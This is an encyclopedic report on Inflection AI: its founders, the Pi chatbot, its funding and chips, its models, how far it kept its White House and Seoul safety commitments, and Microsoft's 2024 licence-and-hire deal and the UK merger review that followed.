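# Inflection AI: its safety record and its effect on the field of frontier AI developers

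## What Inflection was and what it set out to build

Inflection AI is an American artificial intelligence company based in Palo Alto, California. Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded it in March 2022 to make what they called a personal AI, a chatbot that people would talk to as a companion and later rely on as an assistant. The company trained its own large language models, which are systems that learn to produce text from large amounts of existing text, and released a chatbot called Pi in May 2023. That July, it was one of seven companies that made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. In March 2024, Microsoft hired almost all of its staff, including Suleyman and Simonyan, and Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses.

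A foundation model is an AI model trained on very large amounts of data and adaptable to many tasks; large language models are one kind. The UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, examined the Microsoft deal in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), which used "frontier" for models that advance the state of the art. A frontier lab, then, is a company that trains models at or near the limit of what AI can do at the time. OpenAI and Google DeepMind clearly fit that description, but Inflection's inclusion needs to be justified.

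### The founders and the legal form

Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, the London AI lab, in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, and he left Google in 2022. Simonyan, a former DeepMind researcher, became Inflection's chief scientist. Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn and was a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, joined the board. In the founding announcement, which Greylock published, Suleyman described an "AI-first consumer products company" that the firm would incubate. The pitch was that machines would learn human language, so people would no longer have to learn the language of machines.

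The founders made Inflection a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Suleyman, Hoffman and Simonyan (2023) explained in *An Inflection point* that this legally obliged them to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's work, and the public purpose itself. That purpose was to use AI to improve "human well-being and productivity" while respecting individual freedoms and benefiting current and future generations. The founders called public benefit corporations "a modest step in the right direction" that did not cure all the limitations of ordinary companies.

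Suleyman had reason to be modest, having tried more ambitious structures and failed. He described the attempts in a September 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose podcast often covers AI risk. DeepMind's founders made an ethics and safety board a condition of the sale to Google. Later they tried to spin DeepMind out as a "global interest company", with a safety mission written into its charter. Google meanwhile set up an outside ethics board of nine members, which fell apart within a week of a public row over one appointment. Its parent company, Alphabet, then grew too nervous to go ahead with the spin-out. A public benefit corporation is much weaker than either structure, because it gives outsiders no vote and lets the directors decide how much weight to give the public purpose. It also did not curb Suleyman's commercial ambition. According to Axios' *Artificial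 intelligence's $100 billion possibility* (2023), he told an audience in October 2023 that he wanted to build a "multi $100 billion business" and one day take it public.

### Pi

Pi, short for "personal intelligence", came out on 2 May 2023. It was free and could do very little except talk. Suleyman advertised these limits. He listed things Pi would not do, including writing code, school essays and marketing plans, and argued that a chatbot without general abilities was "more constrained and hopefully a little bit more safe as a result" (Kahn, 2023, *DeepMind cofounder's new A.I. chatbot is a good listener*).

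In a demonstration, Kahn mentioned some upcoming deadlines. Pi replied sympathetically, asked about them and offered to help think through the work. Inflection had trained it to keep its replies short, partly because this gave it fewer chances to say something creepy or inappropriate. Pi remembered at least 100 turns of conversation, even after a user logged out and back in, which ChatGPT did not do at the time. Suleyman saw it as a help with loneliness and something to talk to after a bad day. He was careful to say that it was not a therapist and that it would direct users to professional help if they seemed to be in danger.

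Suleyman planned for Pi to start as a companion and, in a "secondary phase", become a "Chief of Staff" that scheduled, prioritised and carried out tasks. He also expected to charge for it eventually, arguing that a company whose users pay has less reason to sell their data or attention. Inflection had not launched the assistant or the subscription by the time Microsoft hired its team.

In March 2024 Inflection reported that Pi had one million daily and six million monthly users, and that the average conversation lasted 33 minutes. The Competition and Markets Authority, however, found that Inflection had a very small share of visits to chatbot websites in Britain and, unlike many competitors, had not materially increased or sustained its user numbers. Website visits miss some of Pi's use, since people could also reach it by phone app, WhatsApp or text message. But the regulator also had the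 company's internal documents, which did not change its conclusion.

### The money and the chips

Inflection raised more money than its product alone would explain. In early 2022 it raised $225 million in a first round from Greylock, Microsoft, Hoffman, Bill Gates, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and others, including Suleyman's DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis and the musician will.i.am. On 29 June 2023 it announced another $1.3 billion, in a round led by Microsoft, Hoffman, Gates, Schmidt and the chipmaker Nvidia, for a total of $1.525 billion. VentureBeat put the resulting valuation at $4 billion. Fortune (2023) noted that rivals such as Anthropic and Cohere had recently announced rounds in the hundreds of millions. Inflection had about 40 employees that September, so it had raised roughly $38 million per employee.

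The money was for computing power. Inflection planned to build a cluster of 22,000 H100s, then Nvidia's leading chip for training AI, with Nvidia and CoreWeave, a company that rents out Nvidia's chips. Inflection called it the largest AI cluster in the world. Nvidia was the round's only new investor, and part of its investment was bound to come back as payment for hardware, either directly or through CoreWeave. Microsoft was an investor, a cloud computing supplier and a lender.

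The figure of 22,000 chips was a plan, though it is often repeated as fact. Two days before the funding news, Inflection AI's *Announcing our collaboration with NVIDIA and CoreWeave on MLPerf* (2023) gave the cluster's actual size as a little over 3,500 chips. In the September interview, Suleyman said that 6,000 were running and that all 22,000 would be by December, with 1,000 to 2,000 arriving each month. But even at 2,000 a month, the cluster would have reached only about 14,000 by the end of the year. In late November the company was still "looking forward" to training on the full 22,000. It announced no model trained on all of them before the Microsoft deal.

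### The models

Inflection built Pi on its own models instead of another company's. It explained in *Inflection-1* (2023) that it did so because it thought a model's initial training mattered as much to quality and safety as the later fine-tuning. It announced three models in nine months. The usual measure of their size is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them.

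| Model | Announced | Training compute | The company's comparison with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-1 | 22 June 2023 | About 4% of GPT-4's | About 72% of GPT-4's average score |
| Inflection-2 | 22 November 2023 | About 10²⁵ operations, on 5,000 H100s | Behind only GPT-4 on MMLU |
| Inflection-2.5 | 7 March 2024 | About 40% of GPT-4's | More than 94% of GPT-4's average score |

GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023, was the leading model throughout. In the technical memo on Inflection-1, Inflection AI claimed the lead only among models trained with no more compute than PaLM 540B, an older Google system. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Inflection-1 scored 72.7, compared with 70.0 for GPT-3.5 and 86.4 for GPT-4. It trailed GPT-4 by more on grade-school mathematics problems, scoring 62.9 against 92.0. It was worse than even GPT-3.5 at writing code, and the company said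 this was because it had not tried to make the model good at coding. The company kept the model's architecture, data and training procedure secret.

Inflection AI made a bolder claim in *Inflection-2* (2023), calling its new model the second most capable language model in the world. The MMLU results gave this some support, as the model outscored Anthropic's Claude 2 and every other model in the comparison except GPT-4. But the company ran the tests itself, and the model had not yet gone through the alignment work that would make it fit for Pi's users.

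Inflection AI's *Inflection-2.5* (2024) shifted the emphasis to efficiency, claiming nearly GPT-4's performance for 40% of the training compute. The company also carefully checked MT-Bench, a popular test, and found that almost a quarter of its reasoning, mathematics and coding questions had wrong reference answers or flawed premises. It published a corrected version. The 40% figure is harder to credit and is at best an estimate, because GPT-4's training compute was undisclosed. The programmer Simon Willison remarked the next day, in *Inflection-2.5* (2024), that he hadn't been aware it was public knowledge. Willison also counted three other models, from Anthropic, Google and Mistral, that had joined GPT-4's class within about a month, so Inflection caught up with the year-old model at about the same time as several competitors.

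All of this is now outdated. Epoch AI found in 2025 that open models small enough to run on a home computer trail the frontier by a year or less. OpenAI's *Introducing dots*, released in September 2026, describes agents that work on complex projects unattended, whereas Pi could only hold a conversation.

### Why someone who feared AI would build it

In September 2023, while Inflection was buying chips, Suleyman published a warning, *The Coming Wave*, written with Michael Bhaskar. Its central idea is containment. In a passage the publisher reprinted in *FROM THE PAGE* (2025), Suleyman defines this as the ability to control, limit and, if need be, close down a technology at any stage of its development or deployment. Sometimes it means stopping a technology from spreading at all. He argues from history that inventors lose control of what they release, and that this matters more when the invention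 is more powerful. Edison meant the phonograph for recording people's thoughts and was horrified when they mostly wanted music, and refrigerator makers had no intention of damaging the ozone layer. Suleyman concludes that technologists carry more responsibility than anyone else, because decisions made at the source can still shape what follows. A review in *Issues in Science and Technology* listed two of the book's distinctive contributions as its treatment of containment as the precondition for managing AI and its ten concrete steps towards containment.

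Someone could accept all of that and still decide not to start an AI company. When Rob Wiblin interviewed Suleyman for 80,000 Hours, he pointed out that Suleyman was building one of the largest supercomputers in the world even though his book calls for ways of "buying time".

Suleyman answered that the main danger lay in the spread of powerful AI to anyone who wants it, rather than in the existence of large models, so a big training run at a company that kept its model to itself was not dangerous. He granted that concentrated power was an equally bad threat of a different kind. He thought misuse by people was imminent, but put AI that escapes human control about a decade off. He said AI would come closer to escaping control if it gained the abilities to act autonomously on its own goals and to improve its own code, and that Inflection was working on neither. "We're not an AGI company," he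 said, meaning that it was not trying to build artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He also argued that the commercial and geopolitical incentives were so strong that others would build these models whether or not Inflection did.

He also argued that people who want to make AI safe have to work on the newest systems, or they will always be a couple of years behind the problems. He thought scale itself helped, because larger models had proved easier to steer towards precise behaviour. Building models also gave developers a say in how AI was governed, he argued, citing the White House commitments. He saw most of the threats in the book as the responsibility of governments, and he wanted some of the voluntary commitments made law, starting with audits of the size of each company's latest model.

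This argument is weakest in what it assumes about influence, because rivals so driven by profit that they would ignore Inflection's restraint are unlikely to copy its good example either. Suleyman could reply that he hoped to influence officials, who do listen to companies with large models. That is plausible, but the case for building would then depend on what the company did with its access to them. His point about keeping the model in-house was also less settled than it sounded. He told Wiblin that Inflection did not offer its model for other developers to build on, but the company had promised such a service "soon" when it announced Inflection-1 in June.

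### How close it came to the frontier

Suleyman expected the field to train models 1,000 times larger within three years. He said Inflection's own models would be 100 times larger than the then-current frontier models within 18 months, or by about March 2025. He also told Wiblin, "We're training models that are bigger than GPT-4."

Inflection's published figures make the larger promise look close to impossible. In November 2023 the company invited recruits to join as it scaled "100x from here", which from Inflection-2 means about 10²⁷ operations. It had rated the full 22,000-chip cluster at 22 exaFLOPS, or 2.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At that rate, training would take about 4.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or 17 months, with every chip running at its theoretical maximum. Less precise arithmetic, which Inflection used for Inflection-2, can roughly double the theoretical speed, but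 real training runs often achieve less than half of it. Inflection would have needed either the complete cluster immediately, devoted to a single model, or a great many more chips. The last model it announced before the Microsoft deal also fell short of the goal of being bigger than GPT-4, since by the company's own account it used less than half of GPT-4's compute. Inflection never announced that it was training a larger one.

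Inflection was a frontier lab in the sense that it trained its own models from scratch, with money and hardware that only a handful of companies had. When it announced Inflection-2 in late November 2023, it could credibly claim second place, but it never led. It was known for models that were warm and patient in conversation, and the Competition and Markets Authority thought competitors could easily copy these abilities if customers came to value them. Inflection never carried out its plan to train models a hundred times larger than GPT-4's generation.

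## Inflection's safety promises and what can be checked

Suleyman argued that companies with large models get a say in how governments handle AI, and he gave the White House commitments as his example. Inflection made those commitments on 21 July 2023, alongside Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

### The White House commitments

The companies made eight promises. They would red-team their models, which means having staff and outside experts try to make the models misbehave. They would share information about risks with governments and one another, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and reward outsiders for reporting faults. They would also develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society such as bias and loss of privacy, and support the use of AI on problems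 like climate change and cancer. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation on the same issues came into force. There was no penalty for breaking them, and the White House set up no way to monitor compliance.

There is little sign that Inflection shaped this text. Inflection AI's *The precautionary principle* (2023), published on the day of the signing, described the company as "working alongside the White House". That November, the company claimed to have been the first to sign up, but signing first is not evidence that it drafted any of the text. The one extra measure it argued for on signing day, a law against using AI and chatbots in election campaigns, is not among the eight promises.

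The promises were also narrower than they looked. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limited those about particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A model had to be stronger than GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and every other model already released.

No model that Inflection released before the Microsoft deal met that test. Inflection-1 and Inflection-2 both trailed GPT-4. Inflection AI called Inflection-2.5 "competitive with" GPT-4, but it still scored lower on average. The promises to red-team major new models and offer bounties for faults in them therefore never formally applied to anything Inflection released. Promises that did not depend on a particular model, such as researching risks to society, applied from the start.

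The White House widened the scope of the commitments when eight more companies signed in September 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the new text covered any model more powerful than the signing company's own best, which would have included both Inflection-2 and Inflection-2.5. It is unclear whether the change bound the original seven companies, and Inflection kept referring to the July commitments. But Inflection never used the scope clause as an excuse. It described its red-teaming as consistent with the commitments and said it had started a bug bounty since making them. It seems fair to judge the company by the promises as a statement of its intentions, even if they didn't strictly oblige it to do much.

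Ee and O'Brien noted another gap at the time in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. The companies had agreed to red-team their models but had not agreed how the results would affect decisions to release them. Inflection gave its own answer to that question three months later.

### The frontier safety policy

Before hosting an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the British government asked leading AI companies to set out their policies in nine areas of safety. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), by the researcher Nate Soares, names the seven companies it asked. They were the same companies that had gone to the White House in July, with DeepMind answering for Google. Inflection AI's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023), dated 30 October, has nine parts because the government asked about nine areas.

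At about the same time, Inflection endorsed a second set of principles in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*. It listed the code's 11 actions, from testing models before release to protecting personal data, and said it supported them all. It also said it would attend the Bletchley summit. Neither statement added much that anyone could check, because companies did not sign the G7 code as they had signed the White House commitments, and the Bletchley declaration was for governments to sign. The nine-part policy is therefore the fullest account of what Inflection said it did.

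Inflection said it would not launch a model that failed its internal standards, which covered harmful information, hateful or discriminatory conduct and explicit content, among other things. It said an in-house safety team, "not beholden to a product or technical team", could delay a launch or scrap a feature. The same team was said to watch for misuse around the clock, using "tripwire" systems that alerted on-call staff when a user seemed to be working systematically to defeat the safeguards. This arrangement is more definite than anything in the White House text, but the only evidence for it is the company's word, since Inflection published neither the standards nor an example of the team holding back a launch or feature.

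Inflection's promises did not include a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer commits in advance to add protections or stop. The company promised to increase scale in phases while checking safety "at each step", but it did not define the steps or say which result would halt them. AI companies had begun publishing policies of this kind in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in every policy it studied for the first edition in August 2024. Inflection did set some controls that applied before launch, such as restricted access to its data and code and a review of all training data by its lawyers and chief executive. But the only consequence it specified for failing a safety evaluation was that the model would not launch. That fits Suleyman's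 view that a big training run is harmless while the company keeps the model to itself, but it means Inflection named no test result that would have stopped it from training a dangerous model.

The policy also contained several promises about the future, and these are easier to check.

The first was a technical safety paper. Inflection called it "forthcoming" on the day it signed in July. In October the company called it its "next milestone" and described it as a companion to the June memo on Inflection-1's performance. There is no public trace of it. Wang and colleagues, who looked for evidence of each signatory's conduct up to the end of 2024, cited no such paper and found no published safety evaluations or adversarial testing results from Inflection.

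The company also said it was setting up a process to release safety documentation with each new model. It announced Inflection-2 23 days later. The announcement had several tables of benchmark results and one paragraph on safety, in which Inflection AI said that its safety team made sure its models were "rigorously evaluated" but reported no evaluation. In the company's defence, the model had not yet gone through alignment work or reached Pi's users. That defence is weaker for Inflection-2.5, which went to all of Pi's users on the day it was announced. Wang and colleagues found no public safety report for Inflection-2.5, although they concentrated on a later Inflection model and could have missed one.

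By October Inflection was piloting a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting faults. Only researchers it invited could take part, but it intended to open the programme to the public before the end of the year. There is no public record that it did. The pilot sounds better than some larger companies' schemes, because it covered faults in the model's behaviour as well as ordinary security holes. These faults included new kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman complained that OpenAI's bounty excluded problems with its models and that Google, Microsoft and Meta left out jailbreaks. He thought OpenAI had failed to keep the promise but the other three had technically complied, because the White House had worded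 it so vaguely.

Inflection had already worked with mental health professionals on how Pi handled difficult conversations, and had begun to investigate whether its models posed a biosecurity risk. It said a wider effort on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks was under way. No results from this work are public. Inflection could have said which risks it had tested for and whether the model passed, without giving the details of weapons tests, which a company might reasonably withhold.

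Inflection was better placed to keep its last promise than any of the others. It said it was building a team to research the psychology and sociology of AI companionship and would release the findings "as we enter 2024". Pi's long daily conversations with users gave the company unusually good material for studying whether a chatbot companion helps people or makes them dependent. There is no public record of the research.

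Inflection may have done some of this work privately, so the lack of a public trace doesn't prove that it broke its promises. Microsoft also hired the team less than five months after the policy came out. Only the bug bounty had a firm deadline before the deal.

### Scaling and caution

Critics can point out that Inflection called for caution while scaling up as fast as it could. *What do we know about Mustafa Suleyman's position on AI Safety?*, a forum post that collects his public statements, notes that Suleyman signed the Center for AI Safety's open letter, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. On the day of the signing, his company warned that AI might overtake people at every cognitive task within a decade, and said the work of making AI safe was still in "its earliest phase". Four months later, Inflection was recruiting people to help it scale a hundredfold.

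In its signing-day post, Inflection complained that AI safety was stuck in meetings, academic journals, "breathless op-eds and Twitter threads", with too little tangible progress. It said the founders had started the company for this reason. On this view, people who build AI products do safety work that commentators cannot.

Inflection published detailed results on how well its models did in exams but almost nothing on how safe they were. A company that dismisses papers and meetings in favour of concrete progress should be able to show some. Inflection was partly right about the value of practical work, since somebody has to watch for abuse around the clock, and a think tank without users can't learn how a chatbot behaves with someone in distress. Its small staff and short life partly explain why it published so little on safety, but a company with so much money for chips could presumably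 have paid a few more people to write up its safety tests.

A developer could call for caution and grow its models a hundredfold without contradiction if it said beforehand what would make it stop and let outsiders see whether it had reached that point. Inflection did neither, so the criticism holds even for someone who accepts that safety work needs people who build the models.

### What outsiders found

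The best independent evidence in Inflection's favour is a February 2024 review of how AI companies handled vulnerability reports, done while Inflection's original team was still in place. Adam Jones examined the companies' reporting processes and sent them test reports. *How are AI companies doing with their voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting?* gave Inflection 16 out of 20, which placed it fifth among the 16 organisations, ahead of Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. The standard was low, since a company could get 17 points just by listing a contact email address and answering its messages, and Inflection fell one point short of that. But it had a channel for outsiders, and the channel worked better than most. Jones did not score bug bounties.

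Inflection did much worse on disclosure. The first Foundation Model Transparency Index, published by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues in October 2023, scored ten developers on 100 indicators of how much they revealed about their models, including the data, computing power and risks. Inflection scored 21 out of 100, against an average of 37, and only Amazon scored lower. Outsiders can't tell whether a company that discloses so little is careful.

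Wang and colleagues made the most thorough check of the White House commitments. They broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what each had made public by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time. The whole team settled the disagreements. Inflection met 11 indicators, or 36.7%. The seven July signatories averaged 69.0%, or 74.4% without Inflection. Inflection scored 30 percentage points below the next lowest of the seven and also below the 44.6% average of the companies that signed in September.

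| Promise | Inflection's points | Average of the other six July signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 0 of 3 | 2.0 |
| Sharing information | 1 of 4 | 3.3 |
| Protecting model weights | 0 of 3 | 1.3 |
| Rewarding reports of faults | 1 of 2 | 1.5 |
| Marking audio and images | 4 of 4 | 4.0 |
| Public reporting | 3 of 7 | 5.7 |
| Research on risks to society | 2 of 4 | 3.0 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 0 of 3 | 1.5 |

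Even 11 points somewhat overstates the company's performance. It got all four points for marking audio and images because the researchers judged that its main models produced neither, and they gave full points to any company whose models didn't. Nearly every company received another three of the points, which were for joining a US government consortium on AI safety, describing what its models could do and listing prohibited uses.

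That leaves four points specific to Inflection, for its bug bounty, its list of known limitations, its safety team and its work on child safety. For the first three, Wang and colleagues cited only Inflection's own policy. Only Inflection and Google got the point for an empowered safety team, and Inflection's rests on its statement that the team had authority to block malicious users and limit harm. The bounty point looks generous, because Cohere, another AI developer, also had an invitation-only bounty but got no point. The researchers thought Cohere had given too little information about the programme. Only the child safety point has a second source, from Thorn, a non-profit that fights child sexual abuse and works with Inflection.

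The scoring was harsh in other places. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published, but of the eight promises, only the one on public reporting required a company to publish anything. Inflection said that it restricted access to its data and code and that it could not reveal all its security measures, but it got no points for security because it had not mentioned model weights specifically. It also got none for red-teaming, although it described using an in-house team and outside experts, because it had not shown that their tests covered the risks named in the commitments. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have acted on the promise.

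Inflection also scored lower because it did not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum five days after the White House announcement. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, leaving Inflection as the only one of the original seven companies outside it. Wang and colleagues gave all six members two points for sharing information, largely because of their membership. With those two points Inflection would have scored 43%, still well below the next-lowest July signatory, at 67%.

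The date of the study matters more, because the researchers stopped collecting evidence nine months after most of Inflection's staff had left, and they scored Inflection 3.0, a model released after the departures. The result therefore combines the original team's promises with a later team's product. It can't show how well the original company would have done if it had continued, but it does show how little of its safety work the company had published before it broke up, since anything published in 2023 would still have counted.

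MIT Technology Review also asked the seven companies what they had done to keep their commitments, for an article on the first anniversary in July 2024. Wang and colleagues note that six replied and Inflection did not. That may mean only that the people who could have answered were by then working for Microsoft.

### A new promise after the team had gone

Inflection made its most demanding promise after it had lost its team. On 21 May 2024, two months after the Microsoft deal, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to new commitments at an AI summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Inflection as a signatory.

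Under the Seoul commitments, each company agreed to three things missing from the 2023 policy. It would set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, explain how it had chosen them, and say what it would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model. Each company was to publish this in a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

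There is no public trace of a framework from Inflection. The company is missing from METR's December 2025 list of the 12 companies that had published one, as are five other Seoul signatories: IBM, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The list does include all six companies that appeared with Inflection at the White House. Companies have not always kept to the frameworks they published. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reported in July 2026 that the largest of these companies had weakened key commitments as their models grew more powerful.

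Inflection could reasonably excuse not publishing a framework by saying it had nothing to put in one. The Seoul commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and by May 2024 the company had turned to selling AI to businesses. But that would not explain why it signed the commitments.

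## The Microsoft deal and what it shows about independent labs

When Inflection signed the Seoul commitments, it had already lost nearly everyone who could have carried them out. On 19 March 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of their colleagues for a new consumer AI division. This was a licence-and-hire deal, or acqui-hire, in which a large company hires a start-up's team and licenses its technology without buying the company. Amazon and Google have since made similar deals with other AI start-ups, which raises the question of whether an independent lab can last.

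### The terms

The Competition and Markets Authority described the deal's five parts in its decision but kept the sums and staff numbers confidential, so the figures below come from press reports.

| Part | Terms | Reported sum |
|---|---|---|
| Job offers | Microsoft made offers to all of Inflection's roughly 70 staff, and almost all of them moved | Undisclosed |
| Licence | Microsoft could use Inflection's technology, without exclusive rights to it | $620 million |
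| Waiver | Inflection and its shareholders gave up any legal claims over the hiring | $30–33 million |
| Credit line | Microsoft increased an existing credit line and removed restrictions on its use | Undisclosed |
| Transition service | Some of the engineers Microsoft had hired would give Inflection technical support for a limited time | Undisclosed |

Fast Company's *Microsoft's Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion* reports that both companies confirmed the licence fee. The waiver was a condition of the job offers. The licence covered only what Inflection had developed by the date of the deal, and Inflection could still license the same technology to anyone else.

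Microsoft told the authority that it had no reason to buy Inflection outright because it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and did not want a second one, Pi's users, or the brand. The Information reported that Microsoft did not want the deal to look like an acquisition. Both could be true, since US regulators were already examining Microsoft's AI investments. Hoffman sat on the boards of both companies but, according to McKay's *Microsoft Reportedly Paying Inflection $650 Million for AI Talent and Tech*, recused himself from both boards' votes on the deal.

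### What investors got back

Investors in Inflection's first round were to receive 1.5 times their money, and those in the second 1.1 times. These returns came to about $1.77 billion (1.5 × $225 million plus 1.1 × $1.3 billion), so Microsoft's $653 million could not have covered them. Microsoft's payment was about 43% of the $1.525 billion Inflection had raised.

Accounts differ on how Inflection closed the gap. According to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, the company added its own cash and investors kept their shares. Silicon UK's *Microsoft Pays Inflection AI $650m After Poaching Staff* reported that the promised returns included the value of those shares. If so, some investors got part of their return as a stake in a company that had just lost its team. Fast Company saw an internal document that budgeted $380 million for buying back shares, enough to repay the first round but only a small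 part of the second. Hu and Varghese reported in *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* that some of the second round was cloud computing credit. Inflection therefore never had the full $1.3 billion in cash to give back.

Hoffman called this a "good outcome" for all of Inflection's investors. That was a fair description for the early investors, but those who had invested at a $4 billion valuation only nine months before roughly got their money back.

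Fast Company's source valued the whole deal at more than $1 billion, including Microsoft's pay packages for the staff. Suleyman's package took account of his stake in Inflection, and he would receive part of the package in Microsoft shares over ten years. In an ordinary purchase, a founder and the other shareholders divide the purchase price. Here Microsoft appears to have paid for part of Suleyman's stake separately, through his salary and stock.

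### Why Inflection gave up

Pi was less popular than most of its rivals. The authority found that it ranked tenth of 14 chatbots by British web visits in February 2024, well behind the ninth. Its share was below 5%, compared with 60–70% for ChatGPT, and stayed roughly flat from January to April while many competitors grew. Microsoft had picked the 14 chatbots and warned that the list was incomplete, but the authority also looked at monthly user numbers and concluded that Pi was small and not gaining on its rivals.

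The authority found Inflection's model broadly comparable with many competitors in general intelligence and accuracy, so the model was not obviously the problem. Inflection had relied on emotional intelligence to set Pi apart, but few people in the industry seemed to care about it. Most competitors that the authority asked knew little about Inflection's product, and several said other chatbots had similar qualities. Microsoft regularly tracked other rivals in its internal documents but rarely mentioned Inflection.

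Inflection had also only just started to look for business customers. The authority found a handful of internal documents from early 2024 in which Inflection discussed the idea, treating it as secondary to Pi. None of the potential customers the authority contacted could name anything that made Inflection's models more attractive than those of more established suppliers.

These were the authority's findings, but the claim that Pi had too few users for subscriptions to fund the development of new models came from Microsoft. Microsoft had an interest in saying this, because the deal would seem less harmful to competition if Inflection looked weak. But Suleyman made a similar point in public, saying that Inflection had not found an effective business model, according to *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million*, a Bloomberg report in Daily Maverick.

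The authority found "compelling evidence" that Inflection would have struggled to achieve its ambitions, but it did not find that the company was about to run out of money. It judges a merger by comparing what happened with what would probably have happened otherwise (the counterfactual). Nobody gave it evidence that Inflection's position would have changed without the deal, so it used the conditions before the deal as its baseline. Merging companies often have good reason to argue that the smaller one would have failed anyway, because losing a failing competitor does little harm to competition. Neither company argued this, which suggests that Inflection was not about to collapse. This evidence is not conclusive, because Microsoft's main defence was that no merger had taken place.

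The founders already had doubts in the autumn of 2023, when Hoffman and Suleyman met to discuss Inflection's "uncertain future", according to Bloomberg Law's *Inside Startup Inflection AI's 2024 Decision to Join Microsoft* (2025). The company was still saying publicly that it planned to scale up a hundredfold. Siegler thought Inflection had probably not spent much of its last funding round, but noted reports that it was trying to raise more before the deal. That would make sense if the founders were worried about the cost of the next models rather than immediate expenses.

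### Why a hiring deal counted as a merger

British merger law applies only when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct. An enterprise is all or part of a business's activities. A company that buys equipment or hires people on the open market has acquired only "bare assets", which the law does not cover.

Microsoft argued that employees had decided individually whether to move, that no offer depended on anyone else accepting, and that Inflection still owned Pi and its technology. Microsoft said it needed the licence only so that its new staff could use what they knew without being sued.

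The authority disagreed. AI products quickly become outdated unless people who understand them keep developing them, so it considered the team the core of the business. The people Microsoft hired already shared projects, know-how and ways of working, and they continued at least Inflection's consumer work inside Microsoft. Together they were worth more than the same number of engineers hired separately. The authority concluded that the team and its know-how would have been enough to count as an enterprise, and that the licence strengthened the case.

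That alone did not give the authority jurisdiction. Inflection's British turnover was too low for one legal test, so the authority used another, which requires the merging businesses to together supply at least a quarter of some product in Britain. It counted ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's share because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. With ChatGPT included, the combined share was 60–70%, and Pi's small addition was enough to satisfy the test.

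It then considered whether the deal might reduce competition in consumer chatbots or in foundation models. It found no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition in either and cleared the deal on 4 September 2024. The assessment did not cover safety, so the clearance is not evidence about whether the field was worse off for losing a lab that had made safety commitments. The legal reasoning could matter more than the result, because the deal was cleared on the basis of Inflection's weakness as a competitor. If a company tried to hire away the team of a much stronger lab, the same definition of a merger would apply, but that reason for clearing the deal would not.

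Germany's competition authority also considered the deal a merger but lacked jurisdiction because Inflection had no substantial operations there. The European Commission dropped its inquiry after the member states that had asked for it withdrew their requests. The US Federal Trade Commission's investigation was the only one still open in December 2024, according to *Inflection's CEO talks about rebuilding a startup* (Hays, 2024).

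### Can an independent lab last?

Other AI start-ups lost their leaders in the same way. Amazon hired the chief executive and much of the team of Adept, which was building AI agents, in June 2024. Google hired the founders of the chatbot company Character.AI in August 2024, and the chief executive and some of the staff of Windsurf, which made an AI coding tool, in July 2025. In each case, the company that hired them also licensed the start-up's technology.

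Anthropic is the clearest counterexample, because it shows that an independent lab can at least survive long enough to become one of the world's most valuable companies. It was founded a year before Inflection, is also a public benefit corporation, and signed the same White House commitments. By June 2026, it and OpenAI were together valued at £1.35 trillion and preparing to list on the stock market, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and OpenAI Face a Six-Month Test* (2026).

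Consumer popularity does not explain the difference. In February 2024, Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, and Pi each had 0–5% of British web visits, though Claude's share may have been much larger than Pi's. Character.AI ranked third, with 5–10%, but its founders still left for Google.

Model quality may have mattered more. Claude's share rose to 5–10% in March 2024, the month Anthropic released its Claude 3 models. Inflection upgraded Pi to Inflection-2.5 that month, but Pi's share barely moved. This comparison is only suggestive, because most of Pi's team left less than two weeks after the upgrade, but it fits the authority's view that good test scores were not enough to win Pi users.

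A shortage of chips does not explain Inflection's decision in March 2024 well. Inflection had more chips than most start-ups, and after the team left, it tried to get a partial refund from CoreWeave for capacity it no longer needed. Understanding AI's *The fall of Inflection makes me more skeptical of "scaling laws"* took the failure of a start-up with 22,000 H100s as a reason to doubt that more computing power reliably produces better AI. But Inflection probably never had them all running, so the deal is weak evidence about scaling.

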